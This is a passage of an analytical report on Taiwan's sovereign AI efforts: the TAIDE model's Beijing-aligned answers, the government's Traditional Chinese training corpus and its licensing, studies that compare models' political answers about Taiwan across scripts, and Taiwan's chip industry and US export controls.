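Academia Sinica took down the test page and the download link and blamed "hallucination", meaning fluent but false output. This is a poor explanation, because a model that was simply making things up would not keep giving Beijing's official answers.

Lee Yuh-jye, an Academia Sinica researcher who was also TAIDE's convener, attributed the answers to Chinese web content that had entered the model through Llama 2. He may be right about some of them. But Llama 2 was trained on very little Chinese, and Meta's main collection of text ended in September 2022, five months before the birthday in the model's answer. The model's account of its origins was probably added later. That account matches MOSS, a chatbot that Fudan's laboratory released in February 2023, so the most likely source is example conversations from a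 Chinese chatbot, which the CKIP Lab used to fine-tune the model. If so, Taiwanese researchers introduced the problem themselves during fine-tuning, the stage they could most easily control.

The Taiwanese text in the model's training data was not much help with questions such as who is president of Taiwan, which historical documents don't answer. According to the Global Times, the project cost NT$300,000 (under US$10,000), and its training material included Ming and Qing dynasty documents, classical Chinese and the Traditional Chinese version of Wikipedia.

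### The sovereign AI training corpus

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) opened the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus, an online library of text for AI developers, on 24 December 2025. It began with 600 million tokens in more than 2,000 datasets from over 200 government agencies, according to moda's *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online*. In a March 2026 briefing for local governments, the ministry said it wanted coherent passages of Traditional Chinese that people had written and checked, and that reflected Taiwan's culture and point of view.

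The corpus had 1.1 billion tokens by late January, mostly from the culture and education ministries (Taipei Times, 2026), and just over 2 billion by the end of August (SETN 三立新聞網). By 4 December it had 6.5 billion tokens in more than 8,000 datasets. The environment ministry supplied about 3.5 billion of those tokens (54%), including research on water quality, climate and environmental protection, as moda announced in 報新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026). After a year the corpus was more than ten times its original size, but without the environment ministry's data it would have been only five times that size.

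Most of the environment ministry's text must have arrived after August, while moda was running a competition for contributors. Under the rules, *115 年度臺灣主權AI語料貢獻獎勵活動簡章* (2026), moda ranked agencies only by the number of tokens they had uploaded by 31 October and publicly praised the winners. The environment ministry came first among central agencies. There is no proof that the competition caused the surge in uploads, but ranking by volume encourages agencies to upload their longest material, so a large set of water-quality reports counts for more than a local history.

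### What 6.5 billion tokens can do

Deputy digital minister Hou Yi-hsiu called the corpus the basis for Taiwan's future existence in the AI world, according to the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times. The corpus is small, at about 0.3% of the size of Llama 2's training text and about 16% of what the TAIDE team added in 2024. The real gap may be wider, because in the competition moda counted tokens with OpenAI's older tokenizer, which often splits a Chinese character into two or more pieces. TAIDE's enlarged vocabulary would split the same text into fewer tokens.

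The corpus is far too small to train a useful general model from scratch. A common rule of thumb, which DeepMind researchers worked out in 2022, is that a model needs about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so 6.5 billion tokens would suit a model of about 325 million parameters. That is roughly a twentieth the size of the first commercial TAIDE.

The corpus is better suited to continued pretraining, which takes little computing time at this scale. At the rate of the 2024 TAIDE run, one pass through the corpus with a 7B model would take about 240 processor hours, or a little over three hours on the project's 72 processors. Adding local text at this stage raised the larger Taiwan-LLM's accuracy on questions about Taiwanese culture from 56% to 71%. But that model was trained on more than five times as much text as the corpus contains, much of it from social media, where people write about pay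 and shopping. Government reports are much cleaner than the general web text that lowered Taiwan-LLM's scores, so they are unlikely to lower scores in the same way, but nobody has published a test of a model before and after training on the corpus.

Developers have started to use the corpus. At moda's December event, the Twinkle AI community described training small language models on it, and two companies presented a customer-service system for finance and a Traditional Chinese model for legal, security and financial work. A chatbot could also search the corpus before answering, which requires accurate documents but no training. However, a few billion tokens can't outweigh the mainland text in a large foreign base model. If the corpus were added to Gemma 3's training text without repetition, it would make up about 0.05% of the total. Google could repeat it many times, but Taiwan has no way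 to make Google do that.

### Licences and the appeal to publishers

Agencies can put text in the corpus under either of two licences. The government's existing open data licence permits any use and is irrevocable. The newer one, which moda drew up with the Intellectual Property Office, permits AI training only. Developers must name the source dataset and label their model's output as AI-generated. The output must not closely resemble the original texts or damage their market. After training, the original licence no longer governs the model, so its developer can sell it.

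Laws, official documents, press releases and official examination questions have no copyright in Taiwan, so using them needs no permission. For commissioned reports, the contractor may still own the text or may have included other people's work. According to the briefing, agencies should get permission from those owners first.

Companies, researchers, schools and individuals from Taiwan or abroad can apply for access, but they have to describe their project, the model and their computing resources. Previous contributors get priority. By the end of August 2026, 59 people and organisations had applied, including the computer maker Asus.

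On 15 September 2026 moda asked publishers and e-book platforms for books, introductions and sample chapters whose owners agreed to license them, and for works whose copyright had expired. Individual authors could contribute through a publisher. Participation was voluntary and unpaid, and contributors could ask to withdraw, according to Lin Cheng-chih (林承志), writing for yam News in October 2026.

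The response was weak, with only 111 of the corpus's 7,161 datasets (1.6%) coming from outside government in mid-October. Lee Po-feng, who chairs the Open Culture Foundation, said that anyone asking for free licences would be ignored. His foundation had helped a small AI project get text from media and teaching companies by offering a one-off fee, a two-year limit on use and early access to the finished model. Wang Jung-wen, chairman of the publisher Yuan-Liou, also thought it pointless to ask writers and publishers to donate their rights.

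The critics disagree about whether and how to change the law. Chen wants an exception for text and data mining, with disputes going to civil instead of criminal courts, and collective licensing of the kind that lets a shop play music without contacting every songwriter. Chang opposes changing the law. He points out that database companies have always negotiated with publishers and shared their revenue, and he thinks the government should set an example by paying. 李姿儀 and 李諺樺 (2026) propose an exception with fair pay, a right to opt out and a duty of transparency. This would address the main objection to a plain exception, that authors would lose their bargaining power just as their work became valuable. It would also require someone to set prices and check what developers had used.

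By 22 October, after a meeting with the culture ministry and the Intellectual Property Office, moda had announced that it now wanted AI companies to pay for the data they use. It did not specify rates, how the money would be divided or when payments would start.

### Whether contributing text counts as democratic input

Individuals can contribute to the corpus, and the competition rules include them in the private category. An author who contributes a novel has some influence on a model trained on it, but decides only whether that text goes in. Officials at moda wrote the criteria for what belongs in the corpus, and each developer decides what to use and what behaviour to train for. The ministry held 13 meetings and briefings and five workshops on the corpus by March 2026, but these were meant to settle doubts and help agencies upload their text.

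The test that Ovadya and colleagues propose for democratic input requires some equality among participants at an essential stage of the decision. Contributors to a corpus have no such equality, because their influence depends on how much text they own. One ministry accounts for more than half of the corpus. Academia Sinica, whose own model went badly wrong in 2023, contributed about 6.2 million tokens, or 0.1%. Consent to the use of one's work is valuable, but it is closer to a property right than to a vote.

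The right to refuse is also uneven. A publisher can decline or withdraw, although withdrawals go through a review under the corpus's operating manual. Removing a dataset from the website does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. The developer would have to retrain the model to do that, and moda's licence deliberately separates the finished model from the original text. People who appear in government text but don't own it have even less say. The briefing includes a request for local governments to supply anonymised replies from their customer-service mailboxes. Anonymising the replies protects residents' privacy but does not give residents a chance to refuse.

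Taiwan's smaller languages depend heavily on the state for text. Most people who speak Taiwanese Hokkien write in Mandarin, so there is little ordinary Hokkien prose to collect. The education ministry contributed dictionaries of Hokkien, Hakka and Mandarin, and the public broadcaster's Hokkien channel contributed programme transcripts, which are probably more useful for learning how people talk. The Central News Agency reported that the Hakka Affairs Council added about 20 million tokens in July 2026. These tokens, now about 0.3% of the corpus, include poetry, teaching materials and oral transcripts, but also policy research, some of it presumably in Mandarin. moda's *Taiwan AI Training Corpus* names the Council of Indigenous Peoples as a partner but gives no figure for the amount of text in any Indigenous language.

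Mandarin easily displaces Taiwanese Hokkien, even in the ministry's sample application form. The form's fictional applicant wants to train a Hokkien model based on Meta's Llama 3 but asks for two Mandarin dictionaries.

Copyright is also the wrong test of consent for Indigenous languages. An agency may own the copyright in a written collection of stories that a community regards as its own, and moda's licence requires only that the agency have the rights. Taiwan has had a law since 2007 that lets Indigenous peoples register collective rights in traditional creations, so the idea that a community could refuse consent is not new there.

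Before the corpus opened, Ko Chih-en, a Kuomintang legislator, asked for neutrality in collecting the data because whoever controls it shapes a model's answers, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan allocates NT$40M for sovereign AI development* (2025). The number of contributors offers some protection. The three local governments that won the 2026 competition, Taichung, Kaohsiung and Taipei, had mayors from both main parties. Reports on water quality, which now make up a large part of the corpus, are also unlikely to bias a chatbot toward President Lai.

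A subtler bias is more likely. The briefing lists annual policy plans, white papers, reports to councils and publicity for events as documents for local governments to provide. Officials write such documents partly to present their own work in a good light, so a model trained mainly on them will learn much more about how a city describes its new housing policy than about why tenants objected to it. Developers can balance this with newspapers, novels and forum posts, if they can get the rights to copy them.

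## Whether Taiwanese models answer differently about Taiwan

Language models built outside Taiwan answer questions about Taiwan differently depending on the language and script of the question. It is much less clear whether Taiwanese models do any better. Only one published study from outside the TAIDE project seems to have tested the model's political answers, and in that study they favored Beijing's position far more often than an ordinary American model's did.

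The Decoder's *Taiwan's "Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine" aims to counter China's grip* presented TAIDE as a counterweight to Chinese influence. The argument for this is that models absorb the views in their training text, much Chinese-language text reflects the positions of the Chinese state, training on Taiwanese text corrects this, and people in Taiwan then get different answers. There is good evidence for the first two claims but not much for the last two.

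### What Chinese text about Taiwan contains

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in Nature in 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues compared models' answers across many languages. Answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom were more favourable to those countries' governments. Because this is only a correlation, the researchers also studied China in detail. According to Fortune (2026), their case study drew on more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text. In their tests, commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

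These tests date from 2023 and 2024, so the models are old. Fortune points out that the results also don't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. Beijing didn't need to, because a government that controls what newspapers print also changes the text that foreign companies later collect.

The best evidence on text about Taiwan in particular comes from *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko 2026). Ju-Chun Ko, a Kuomintang legislator who also teaches at National Taiwan University, sampled 740,000 Chinese documents from FineWeb-2, an open collection of web text. About 85% were in Simplified characters. Among the documents that mentioned Taiwan, 14.5% of those in Simplified characters used at least one of Beijing's terms, such as "Taiwan authorities" for the government, compared with 3.9% of those in Traditional characters. Terms that treat the Republic of China as a state, such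 as the names of its legislature and cabinet, appeared in 4.5% of the Simplified documents and 11.4% of the Traditional ones.

Across both scripts, about 11% of the documents on Taiwan used Beijing's terms, about 7% used the Republic's, and most used neither. Chinese web text as a whole therefore leans towards Beijing, but not overwhelmingly. The difference between the scripts is much larger, so a model trained on this text could learn to use the script of a question to predict the expected answer.

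### Deliberate training under Chinese law

A developer can also put state positions into a model deliberately. China's rules for generative AI services offered to the public have been in force since 15 August 2023. As Ko quotes them, they require services to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbid content that would "incite the splitting of the country" or "undermine national unity". Beijing regards Taiwanese independence as splitting the country. A Chinese developer therefore has a legal reason to train its model to give approved answers, whatever the original training text contained.

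In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, and to foreign models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain it.

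Biased text and deliberate training can lead a model to give the same answer about Taiwan, but they need different remedies. Adding Taiwanese text can dilute the biased text if the model's developer agrees to use it. It can do little about deliberate training, because a developer that wants the approved answers will train for them again in the next version. A Taiwanese team can best protect itself by avoiding Chinese base models, as TAIDE has done.

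That protection is incomplete, because developers now use existing models to write training examples for new ones, so an American model's training data can include Chinese material. Academia Sinica's CKIP model probably picked up its Chinese identity this way in 2023. Nvidia's documentation for its recent Nemotron 3.5 Bolt lists training data generated with Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen. When Ko asked Bolt in Chinese whether it supported Taiwanese independence, it usually replied that it was a language model trained by Nvidia researchers. It used Simplified characters even when the question was in Traditional ones. Nobody outside Nvidia can tell whether the Chinese-generated data caused this.

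### The same questions in different scripts

The earlier *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models in February 2026 with ten questions in Traditional Chinese and English. Ten of the models were American, six Chinese and one French. The questions included "Is Taiwan a country?" and "When is Taiwan's National Day?" An answer passed if it acknowledged that Taiwan governs itself and used none of the phrases on a list, such as "inalienable part" of China. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed every question in both languages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed eight in Chinese and all ten in English. DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed every question in both languages.

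Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias, but five models in the study's own results table had the same results in both languages, which leaves twelve. Most of the differences were only one or two answers out of ten. The largest was for DeepSeek Chat, which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko took this and two smaller gaps as a sign that Chinese developers tune their models to spread propaganda to English speakers. The study isn't strong evidence for that, because it left out Simplified Chinese, the script in which one would expect the models' answers to be closest to Beijing's position.

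Ko's October study included it. It used pairs of statements, one consistent with the Republic of China's constitution and government and the other with Beijing's position. One pair was "Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic of China" and "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China". Ko asked models whether each statement was true, in three phrasings, and scored each pair as

d = P(yes to the Republic's statement) − P(yes to Beijing's statement).

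A model that always sides with the Republic scores +1, one that always sides with Beijing scores −1, and one that agrees with everything scores 0. For the Simplified version, software converted the characters and left the wording alone. The average scores over 16 pairs about Taiwan's status were:

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
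| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |

Changing the script moved Bolt's score by 0.53, almost as much as the 0.65 gap between the American and Chinese models in Traditional Chinese. Bolt's probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic was 0.91 in Simplified Chinese, 0.06 in Traditional Chinese and 0.03 in English. Both models scored above 0.9 in every script on similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, so difficulty reading Simplified Chinese does not alone explain the difference.

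Qwen's results also weaken the propaganda theory. Like DeepSeek Chat, it did slightly worse in English than in Traditional Chinese, but it did worst in Simplified Chinese. The open-ended answers showed the effects of deliberate training more clearly. Qwen refused 23 of 27 requests about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and used phrases such as "an inalienable part of China" in 166 of its 243 answers. It also replied in Simplified Chinese to about half of the questions asked in Traditional Chinese.

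Ko's October study tested only two families of models, in heavily compressed versions that fit on one graphics card, and used only 16 pairs. Still, the pattern also appears in another benchmark that Ko cites, in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 passes all ten sovereignty questions in Traditional Chinese but only one in Simplified. A Taiwanese user who tested the model only in Traditional Chinese would see no problem.

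### TAIDE's political answers

Neither of Ko's studies included a Taiwanese model. For that, the evidence goes back to Lin and Fan (2024), in *Unveiling Language-Driven Political Stances in Large Language Models*. They asked eight small models to agree or disagree with 20 statements about China and cross-strait relations, and counted how many answers matched the Chinese government's position. Seven of the models took a side on nearly every question:

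| Model | Developer's country | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAIDE-LX-7B | Taiwan | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Breeze-7B | Taiwan | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama-3-Taiwan-8B | Taiwan | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | United States | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | China | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| GLM-4-9B | China | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| Qwen2-7B | China | 11 | 15 | 9 |

Lin and Fan concluded that most models reflect the views of the country that made them. Taiwan's TAIDE is an exception. It sided with Beijing in 28 of 60 answers, compared with 8 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 19 for the Chinese model Yi. In English, it sided with Beijing more often than Qwen2 did.

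TAIDE probably had no stable position and reacted to the wording of each statement, rather than having absorbed Beijing's views. It sided with Beijing 8, 9 and 11 times out of 20, about as often as coin tosses would. Still, a model that guesses at questions about Taiwan's status can't serve as a counterweight. Lin and Fan also had to change the English prompt for TAIDE because the original produced only blank output.

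Breeze and Llama-3-Taiwan did much better than TAIDE, but about the same as the American model Llama 3.1. Breeze sided with Beijing in 7 of its 60 answers, and Llama-3-Taiwan in 6. Llama 3.1 had little bias for Taiwanese training to correct. The study also can't show what the training changed in TAIDE, because Lin and Fan didn't test Llama 2, the model TAIDE was built on.

They tested the first commercial TAIDE, and the project has since moved to newer base models. No one outside the project appears to have tested the political answers of the versions built on Google's Gemma 3. Such a test would be cheap, because both Gemma 3 and the TAIDE version are free to download and Ko has published the questions and code. Someone could run the pairs through both models in all three scripts and compare the answers to see what TAIDE's training changed. It is strange that the National Science and Technology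 Council hasn't already published this comparison, since officials describe the project partly as protection against Chinese influence.

### Tests of Taiwanese knowledge

Developers have worked much more on measuring what models know about Taiwan. *Measuring Taiwanese Mandarin Language Understanding* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models on 37 subjects, from middle-school to professional level. In July 2024 Project TAME, a Taiwanese model whose project leader came from the manufacturer Pegatron, beat all its rivals over 39 local evaluations. The Taipei Times put its lead at 6.8% over Anthropic's Claude Opus and 9.3% over GPT-4o.

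By 2026 the general models were far ahead. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 100 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One was a sample of about 22,000 questions from Taiwan's national examinations. The other had 1,696 questions on everyday matters such as food, transport rules and public figures, drawn from the Taiwan.md website. Google's Gemini models took the first three places on both, with top scores of 96.4% on the examination questions and 91.6% on the everyday ones.

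The Llama 3.1 version of TAIDE scored 16.5% on the examinations, which is worse than guessing. That score is a poor measure of its knowledge, because models had to mark their answers in a special format and TAIDE did so on only 32% of the questions. When the researchers accepted answers in other formats, it scored 47.9% on the examinations and 55.4% on everyday Taiwan.

These figures do suggest that models learn about Taiwan from local training. With the lenient marking, the typical model did 7.1 points worse on everyday questions than on examinations, while TAIDE did 7.5 points better. A Taiwanese adaptation of Gemma with 4 billion parameters almost matched Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion, on everyday questions (46.2% to 46.9%), although it was 20 points behind on examinations. The people who ran the tests had some interest in the results. The group behind the small Gemma model led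 the study, and one author works at the National Center for High-performance Computing, which helps run TAIDE, although TAIDE still scored poorly.

Knowledge tests don't measure political stance. A model can know that National Day is 10 October and still call Taiwan a province of China. Ko mentions that Chinese models have outperformed Western ones on questions about pictures of daily life in Taiwan. Multiple-choice questions also need one correct answer, so they can't measure how a model handles topics on which Taiwanese people disagree.

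### Whose Taiwan a model should represent

*Driving AI Sovereignty in the Face of DeepSeek Rivalry* (2025), an article in AmCham Taiwan's magazine, describes Taiwan's aim as models that reflect "local identities and democratic norms". This is difficult because Taiwanese people don't share a single identity. *Digital Hegemony and the Reification of Taiwan’s “Unification-Independence” Dichotomy* (Liu, 2026) divides Taiwanese opinion into six camps: immediate unification, unification under certain conditions, the status quo permanently, the status quo with a decision later, independence under certain conditions, and immediate independence. The camps don't neatly match age or party. Many Kuomintang supporters, for example, would accept unification only under certain conditions.

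Liu blames Chinese models for reducing this range to a choice between "one China" and independence, but also blames Taiwan's own government, media and academics. A Taiwanese model trained on their writing could learn the same simplification.

Tests of bias can themselves be biased. The benchmark family that Ko's questions come from automatically fails an answer for phrases such as "Taiwan Province" or "one China", unless the answer attributes them to Beijing in approved wording. But the Republic's constitution still provides for a Taiwan Provincial Government, and its 1992 policy statement used "one China" to mean the Republic of China. When Ko applied the rules to Bolt's open-ended answers, 89 failed, but 64 of those never asserted Beijing's position. Many of these only reported the Chinese government's claims, and some denied them. Ko's February study used similar rules, so its scores for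 Western models are probably too low.

Bolt's probability of agreeing in Simplified Chinese that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic fell from 0.91 to 0.23 when "Taiwan" was replaced with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)".

Ko proposes the Republic's constitution as the common standard for factual questions, because every president since 1996 has taken office under it. Ko would score questions about what should happen to Taiwan separately, as opinions. The constitution works well as a standard for questions about who governs Taiwan or how it chooses a president, but badly for "Is Taiwan part of China?" It distinguishes the Republic's "free area" from its "mainland area", and the law on cross-strait relations counts the mainland as the Republic's territory. But the Democratic Progressive Party's 1999 resolution limits the country's sovereignty to Taiwan and its outlying islands. On this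 question the constitution is closer to the traditional position of Ko's own party, though Ko concedes that no standard is neutral.

A model for the whole country should probably state plainly who governs Taiwan and describe the main camps fairly without choosing between them. It can do this without treating Beijing's claims as equally true. In one of Liu's examples, a small Qwen model said that no country recognises Taiwan as an independent sovereign state. That answer is misleading, whatever one thinks about independence, because it leaves out the roughly one dozen states that have diplomatic relations with the Republic of China.

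Somebody still has to decide which camps a model mentions and what it states as fact. Under the AI Basic Act, the government should aim for AI whose output reflects "the nation's diverse cultural values", as Ko quotes it, but that goal doesn't settle these choices. TAIDE's developers make them, and building the model in Taiwan doesn't give them a mandate to speak for the public. Democratic input could give them one if people from the different camps had a real say in how the model answers.

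### Whether it matters if people use foreign chatbots

Most people in Taiwan who use a chatbot presumably use a foreign one, although good figures are hard to find. Pappano worries in *Is AI Quietly Undermining Taiwanese Identity?* that everyday use of them could weaken Taiwanese identity. If so, even a perfect TAIDE would help only the schools, banks and offices that installed it.

In 2025 Lin Yi-jing, then deputy digital minister, said that foreign models would reflect a Taiwanese perspective only if Taiwan released its data for their developers to train on, according to a broadcast report that Ko cites. Releasing the data would reach many more users than TAIDE, but only if foreign companies chose to use it.

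The need is also smaller than it was, at least for people who write in Traditional characters. GPT-5.2 gave acceptable answers to all ten of Ko's questions in that script. The worst bias is in Simplified Chinese, which people use in Singapore and Malaysia as well as on the mainland. More Taiwanese text might improve only the answers in Traditional Chinese, which are already fairly good, but nobody has tested this yet.

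Giving a model instructions is a cheaper way to change its answers than training it. Ko wrote four sentences of instructions for a version of Qwen that other developers had modified to stop it refusing questions. Among other things, Ko told the model that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state and that it should not present Beijing's claims as fact. Its score rose from +0.20 to +0.97 in Traditional Chinese and from −0.15 to +0.95 in Simplified. Because the instructions contained most of the answers, the result shows that the model follows instructions more than that it understands the subject, and opposite instructions would presumably work too. Still, a Taiwanese school could do the same with a foreign model.

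The better argument for TAIDE is that a school can run it itself and decide when the model changes, whereas OpenAI can change how ChatGPT talks about Taiwan at any time.

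## Taiwan's chip production as a form of democratic provenance

Most of the foreign chatbots that people in Taiwan use run on processors made by a Taiwanese company. Officials in Taipei present this chip production as a service to the world's democracies. It is a much larger contribution to AI than TAIDE, but it is less clear that it makes any AI more democratic.

### What Taiwan makes

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI processors and pay TSMC to make them on silicon discs called wafers. TSMC labels each generation of its process in nanometres, though the labels no longer measure any part of the chip. A lower number means more transistors in the same area and less electricity per calculation. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC took in $46.7 billion, and 79% of its wafer revenue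 came from processes labelled 7 nanometres or below, according to *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026).

TSMC had a record 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported by 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. The figures include older chips, such as those for televisions, so they understate TSMC's lead in AI processors. If Samsung and SMIC earned all of their revenue from advanced processes, which is far from true, and TSMC earned 79% of its second-quarter revenue that way, TSMC would still have about 83% of the three companies' advanced business. That is a rough minimum for TSMC but not for Taiwan, because TSMC also makes some advanced chips in Arizona. It also excludes the processors that Intel makes for itself.

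A large AI processor contains several chips. The machines that print circuits can expose only about 8.6 square centimetres at a time, so designers have to join chips together to make anything bigger. The processor also needs memory very close by, or it sits idle much of the time for lack of data. In advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor chips and stacks of memory side by side on a thin sheet of silicon with extremely fine wiring, then fixes the sheet to a base that connects to the circuit board. Data moves through this wiring far faster than it could across an ordinary board. Packaging can hold up production as much as printing can. The first wafers that TSMC's Arizona plant produced for Nvidia's Blackwell processors, in 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

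Other Taiwanese companies, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, build the finished processors into servers, often in Mexico or the United States. Chips and related parts now make up about 70% of American imports from Taiwan, according to an expert quoted in the Central News Agency's *專家：AI推升台對美出口 避免雙重課稅明年有望推進* (2026).

### "Non-red" and "democratic" supply chains

A "non-red supply chain" is one that excludes China. Domino Theory's *Taiwan's Posturing Over Non-Red Supply Chains* traces the phrase to Kung Ming-hsin in about 2019, when he was a minister without portfolio. He later became Lai's economics minister. The Kuomintang objected at the time that such a policy would "crush industries to death" and argued that Taiwan should stay neutral in the trade war.

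President Lai made the idea central to his foreign policy. In *Inaugural Address of ROC 16th-term President Lai Ching-te* (2024), he called Taiwan "a key player in supply chains for global democracies" and promised to develop five "trusted" industries, the first two being semiconductors and AI. He told American visitors in February 2025 that he wanted to build a non-red supply chain with the United States, and in May he offered to build one for semiconductors with European businesses, according to the Taipei Times. That month, *President Lai gives interview to Nikkei Asia* (2025), in the government magazine Taiwan Today, used "democratic supply chain" and "non-red" for the same policy.

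A factory in Abu Dhabi could be non-red without being democratic. Audrey Tang has compared the non-red supply chain to the Clean Network, an initiative of the first Trump administration to keep components that Beijing controls out of telecommunications. Such a rule excludes some suppliers but sets no requirements for the countries that remain.

Lai's more recent speeches make a modest claim that is easier to defend. At the SEMICON trade show in September 2026, he said that Taiwan had supplied the world reliably "on the foundation of democracy and the rule of law", according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan's chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says* (2026). Customers have good reason to prefer a supplier in a country where courts enforce contracts and the government can't arbitrarily seize a factory. But this is a claim about reliable delivery, and it would be just as true of other manufactured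 products.

While praising Taiwanese investment in the United States, the American official Jacob Helberg told the same audience that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability". Domino Theory points out that companies that leave China because of political risk can use the same reasoning to leave Taiwan. The trade terms Taiwan accepted in 2026 encourage some of that.

### The 2026 agreements with the United States

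Taiwan and the United States have no formal diplomatic relations, so the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and Taiwan's representative office in Washington (TECRO) sign their agreements. Under a memorandum of 15 January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American production, and Taiwan is to guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit. The memorandum sets no deadline for the investment, as vice premier Cheng Li-chiun told Focus Taiwan.

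In return, Taiwanese chipmakers get relief from any future American tariff on semiconductors. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* ties the relief to how much they build in America. A company building an American plant can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity from Taiwan duty-free during construction, and 1.5 times once the plant is finished. For a plant designed for 100,000 wafers a year, that is 250,000 wafers at first and 150,000 later.

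The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade followed on 12 February. In its section on security, AIT and TECRO agreed that Taiwan would "align with export controls in force" in the United States, take further measures to stop advanced chips from reaching "covered nations" (China, Russia, North Korea and Iran), and pursue violators under criminal law. The section does not contain the word "democracy".

The tariff terms have been unstable. *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅 政院：對台美談判結果有信心* (應, 2026) reports that the US Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs that the agreement had capped at 15%, and that Washington turned to Section 301 of its trade law to replace them. In November the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 15% for Taiwan, with exemptions for semiconductors, computers and servers, but kept open an alternative of up to 25%. A hearing is due in January 2027, according to 三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單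 台股14廠快筆記*. The February agreement commits AIT to taking Taiwan's security promises into account when considering tariff exceptions.

### From chips to democratic AI

Lai has not set out a full argument that Taiwanese chips make AI democratic. To get there from his speeches, one would need something like this:

1. Taiwan makes the chips, and Taiwan is a democracy.
2. Taiwan can decide who gets the chips.
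3. Taiwan's decisions favour democratic uses of AI.

The claim about where the chips are made is mostly true. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors from American designs with Dutch machines, and their memory is largely Korean, but those three countries are democracies too. The exception is raw materials. China has a near monopoly on processing rare earths, and in October 2025 it announced that foreign products containing even traces of some of them would need a Chinese export licence. Palmer Luckey, founder of the American weapons company Anduril, told students in Taipei that a company could follow every American rule on Chinese suppliers and still depend on China for raw materials.

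Taiwan's control over who gets the chips is much harder to show. The most important restrictions come from the United States, through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. No advanced chip plant can do without these. The United States used the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei, and extended it in 2022 to chips for Chinese AI in general.

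Taiwan's own rules were far looser. When the legislature held a hearing on 2 November 2026, the government's list of goods restricted for export to China covered 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment but no chips, and there were no matching criminal penalties, according to *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (許, 2026). Taiwan had taken some steps of its own, such as requiring permits for exports to Huawei and SMIC from June 2025, but legislators held the hearing partly to keep the promises in the February agreement.

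Taiwan's choice to follow Washington can fairly be called democratic. Its elected government signed the agreement, and USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* confirms that it has to go to the legislature, where the opposition has more seats than Lai's party. But the agreement also covers decisions that Washington hasn't made yet. When the United States restricts imports from a third country on security grounds and notifies Taiwan, Taiwan is supposed to adopt measures of "equivalent restrictive effect", subject to its own law and after consultation. If a later Taiwanese government signs a new bilateral trade agreement with China, Washington can cancel its own agreement with Taiwan and restore the tariffs.

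Lin (2026), a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, approves of these terms in *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal*. Lin considers the agreement a joint choice and says the arrangement is "largely insulated from ordinary political pressures and domestic dynamics". That insulation may well be what a security arrangement needs, but it is a serious drawback for democratic input because those pressures include pressure from Taiwanese voters. Taiwanese voters also have no say in electing the American government that sets the export controls.

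Taiwan and TSMC cannot control where a chip goes after its sale. In 2024 researchers found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, although Huawei had been cut off from TSMC for years. TSMC had made chips with a matching design for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which it then stopped supplying. In early 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a Taiwanese national at its Taiwan office, with smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers to China through Southeast Asia. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips.

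Taiwan could do more about smuggling than about most of these problems. Some of the people and companies involved are within reach of its police, and criminal penalties would give prosecutors a basis for charges. But that would help Taiwan enforce the policy without letting it choose what the policy is.

The claim that sales favour democratic uses is easier to refute. The covered nations are four rivals of the United States, and most other authoritarian governments can buy with American permission. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 35,000 each of Nvidia's most advanced processors. The following month President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, an older but still powerful processor, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. TSMC makes these processors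 too. Taiwanese voters had no part in either decision, and neither depended on whether the buyer would use the chips democratically.

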